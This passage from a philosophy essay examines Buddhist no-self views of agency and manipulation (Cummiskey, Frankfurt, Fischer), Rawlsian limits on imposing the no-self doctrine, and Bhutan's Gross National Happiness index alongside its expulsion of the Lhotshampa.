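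Cummiskey (2020), in *Ego-less Agency*, accepts the inference that Repetti warns against. He thinks Repetti's executive awareness sounds more like Kant than the Buddha, since it seems to stand over and above the five aggregates. He agrees with Korsgaard that a person can step back from any one of her roles and commitments and ask whether to keep it, but points out that she cannot step back from all of them at once. Ruth can question her thrift because she also loves walking and company, but if she set aside everything she cared about, she would have no basis for deciding.

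Cummiskey also explains why controlling one's desires is not enough for freedom. Harry Frankfurt proposed that people act freely when they have the desires they want to have. Tom, for example, may want a cigarette but wish he didn't. John Martin Fischer objected that a hypnotist could make the two kinds of desire match. Freedom depends on how the match came about and whether the person can recognize and act on reasons. Cummiskey applies this to meditation, which could also produce the match without making anyone wiser. He argues that meditation increases freedom when it helps people see what is true and care about one another.

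Cummiskey is writing about agency, not about what governments may do, but his account gives a Buddhist a good way to explain what is wrong with most manipulation. If a system makes Tom's wish for a town fade by showing him sad pictures of towns whenever he is tired, it bypasses his ability to weigh reasons. Telling him about the floods would use that ability. A Buddhist can make both judgements without assuming an inner self whose authority the system has respected or violated.

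The account could also support paternalism. Cummiskey holds that the freedom Buddhists aim for involves responding to the Dharma, the Buddha's teaching about how things are. If only those who respond to the Dharma are free, most people are not, and a paternalist may conclude that they have little freedom to respect, much as in the *Lotus Sutra*. A Buddhist can avoid this conclusion by treating full responsiveness as an ideal and the ordinary ability to follow reasons as enough to earn respect. Tom has that ability when he changes his mind about a flood plain, even if he never thinks about impermanence.

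### People who believe in a soul

Suppose Maya believes God gave her an immortal soul. A planner proposes to let her farm pass to a copy of her after her death and to ignore her protests, arguing that there is no deep fact about which of them is Maya. Maya can reasonably refuse to have her future decided on this basis. The no-self doctrine is one position in a very old dispute, and intelligent people who have studied the arguments still reject it. The political philosopher John Rawls held that a state may use its power over its citizens only on grounds that reasonable people of different faiths could accept. Neither the Buddhist doctrine nor Maya's belief in a soul meets this standard.

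Buddhists disagree about what the doctrine denies. Cummiskey regards it as the foundation of Buddhist metaphysics, but he describes his own view as a modern version of the Personalists'. Repetti is also drawn to the Personalists and thinks it is an open question whether Buddhism implies that there is an agent. Siderits has questioned the estimate that a quarter of India's monks were Personalists, because it relies on the size of monastic communities that had no official philosophy.

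The principle of skilful means gives Buddhists a reason not to impose the no-self doctrine. On Reeves's interpretation, no teaching can be considered final, because each is suited to a particular situation. If Maya's belief in a soul makes her patient and generous, a skilful teacher might not challenge it.

A Buddhist can fairly reply that every way of running a society relies on contested beliefs. The view that Maya's preferences should be final because they constitute her good is also a controversial theory. But the fairness claim does not depend on that theory. Maya and a Buddhist can both accept a rule that lets people decide about their own lives, Maya because she believes God gave her a conscience, and the Buddhist because people have to walk the path themselves. Such a rule does not help with questions that need one answer for everybody, such as whether copies can inherit land. For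 those questions, the residents can only look for a procedure that all of them have reason to accept.

### Bhutan

Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom with a Buddhist majority, is the best-known example of a state that aims to promote something other than the satisfaction of wants. Its fourth king said in the 1970s that Gross National Happiness mattered more than gross national product. The 2008 constitution, which also introduced parliamentary democracy, requires the state to promote the conditions for pursuing Gross National Happiness.

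The government measures progress with a survey covering nine areas of life, including health, education, living standards, time use, culture and psychological well-being. For each of 33 indicators, it sets a level that counts as enough. Eight hours of sleep are enough, for example, and ten hours do not raise the score. The survey counts a person as happy if she has enough in at least 66% of the indicators, after weighting. The national index is then:

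index = share of people who are happy + (share who are not yet happy × the average proportion of indicators in which they have enough)

In the 2022 survey, 48.1% of people were happy. The other 51.9% had enough in about 58% of the weighted indicators, so the index was 0.481 + (0.519 × 0.58), or about 0.78. It had been 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015.

The thresholds suit the Buddhist view of craving. If shop windows make Tom want more things and he gets them, the index rises only if one of them brings him up to a threshold. But the officials who choose the thresholds also decide what a good life contains. The survey's indicators include how often people pray, meditate and consider karma, and how important they consider *driglam namzha*, a traditional code of dress and conduct, so an atheist scores lower on these indicators than an equally contented Buddhist.

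In the late 1980s, the same code was part of a campaign against the Lhotshampa, a Nepali-speaking and mostly Hindu people in the south. The government required them to follow it in public, took Nepali out of the schools and used a strict census to reclassify many of them as illegal immigrants. After protests in 1990, around 100,000 people, roughly a sixth of the population, fled or were forced out. Most spent many years in refugee camps in Nepal before other countries, mainly the United States, took them in. The government has said that many were not citizens or left voluntarily.

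The expulsion shows that Buddhist culture and an official concern for happiness did not prevent the state from treating one group's way of life as the standard for everyone. The index did not cause the expulsion, which happened about twenty years before the first full survey. Nothing in the no-self doctrine supports it either, and governments that claim to serve their people's preferences have also expelled minorities.

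More recently, large numbers of mostly young Bhutanese have moved abroad for work and study, many of them to Australia. They may be looking for higher wages than Bhutan could have offered under any policy, so their departure is not necessarily proof that the policy has failed, though some people see it that way. A strict Buddhist might call their hopes craving, but the decision to emigrate doesn't show whether they are. The index covers only people who are still in the country, so emigration can raise it without improving anyone's life there. If 48 people out of a hundred are happy and ten of the others leave, the happy share rises to 53%.

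Bhutan's emigrants may not share its idea of happiness, but they have at least been able to leave, as a monk can leave his monastery. The Lhotshampa who wanted to stay had no choice about leaving, and Bhutan has allowed almost none of those who fled to return.
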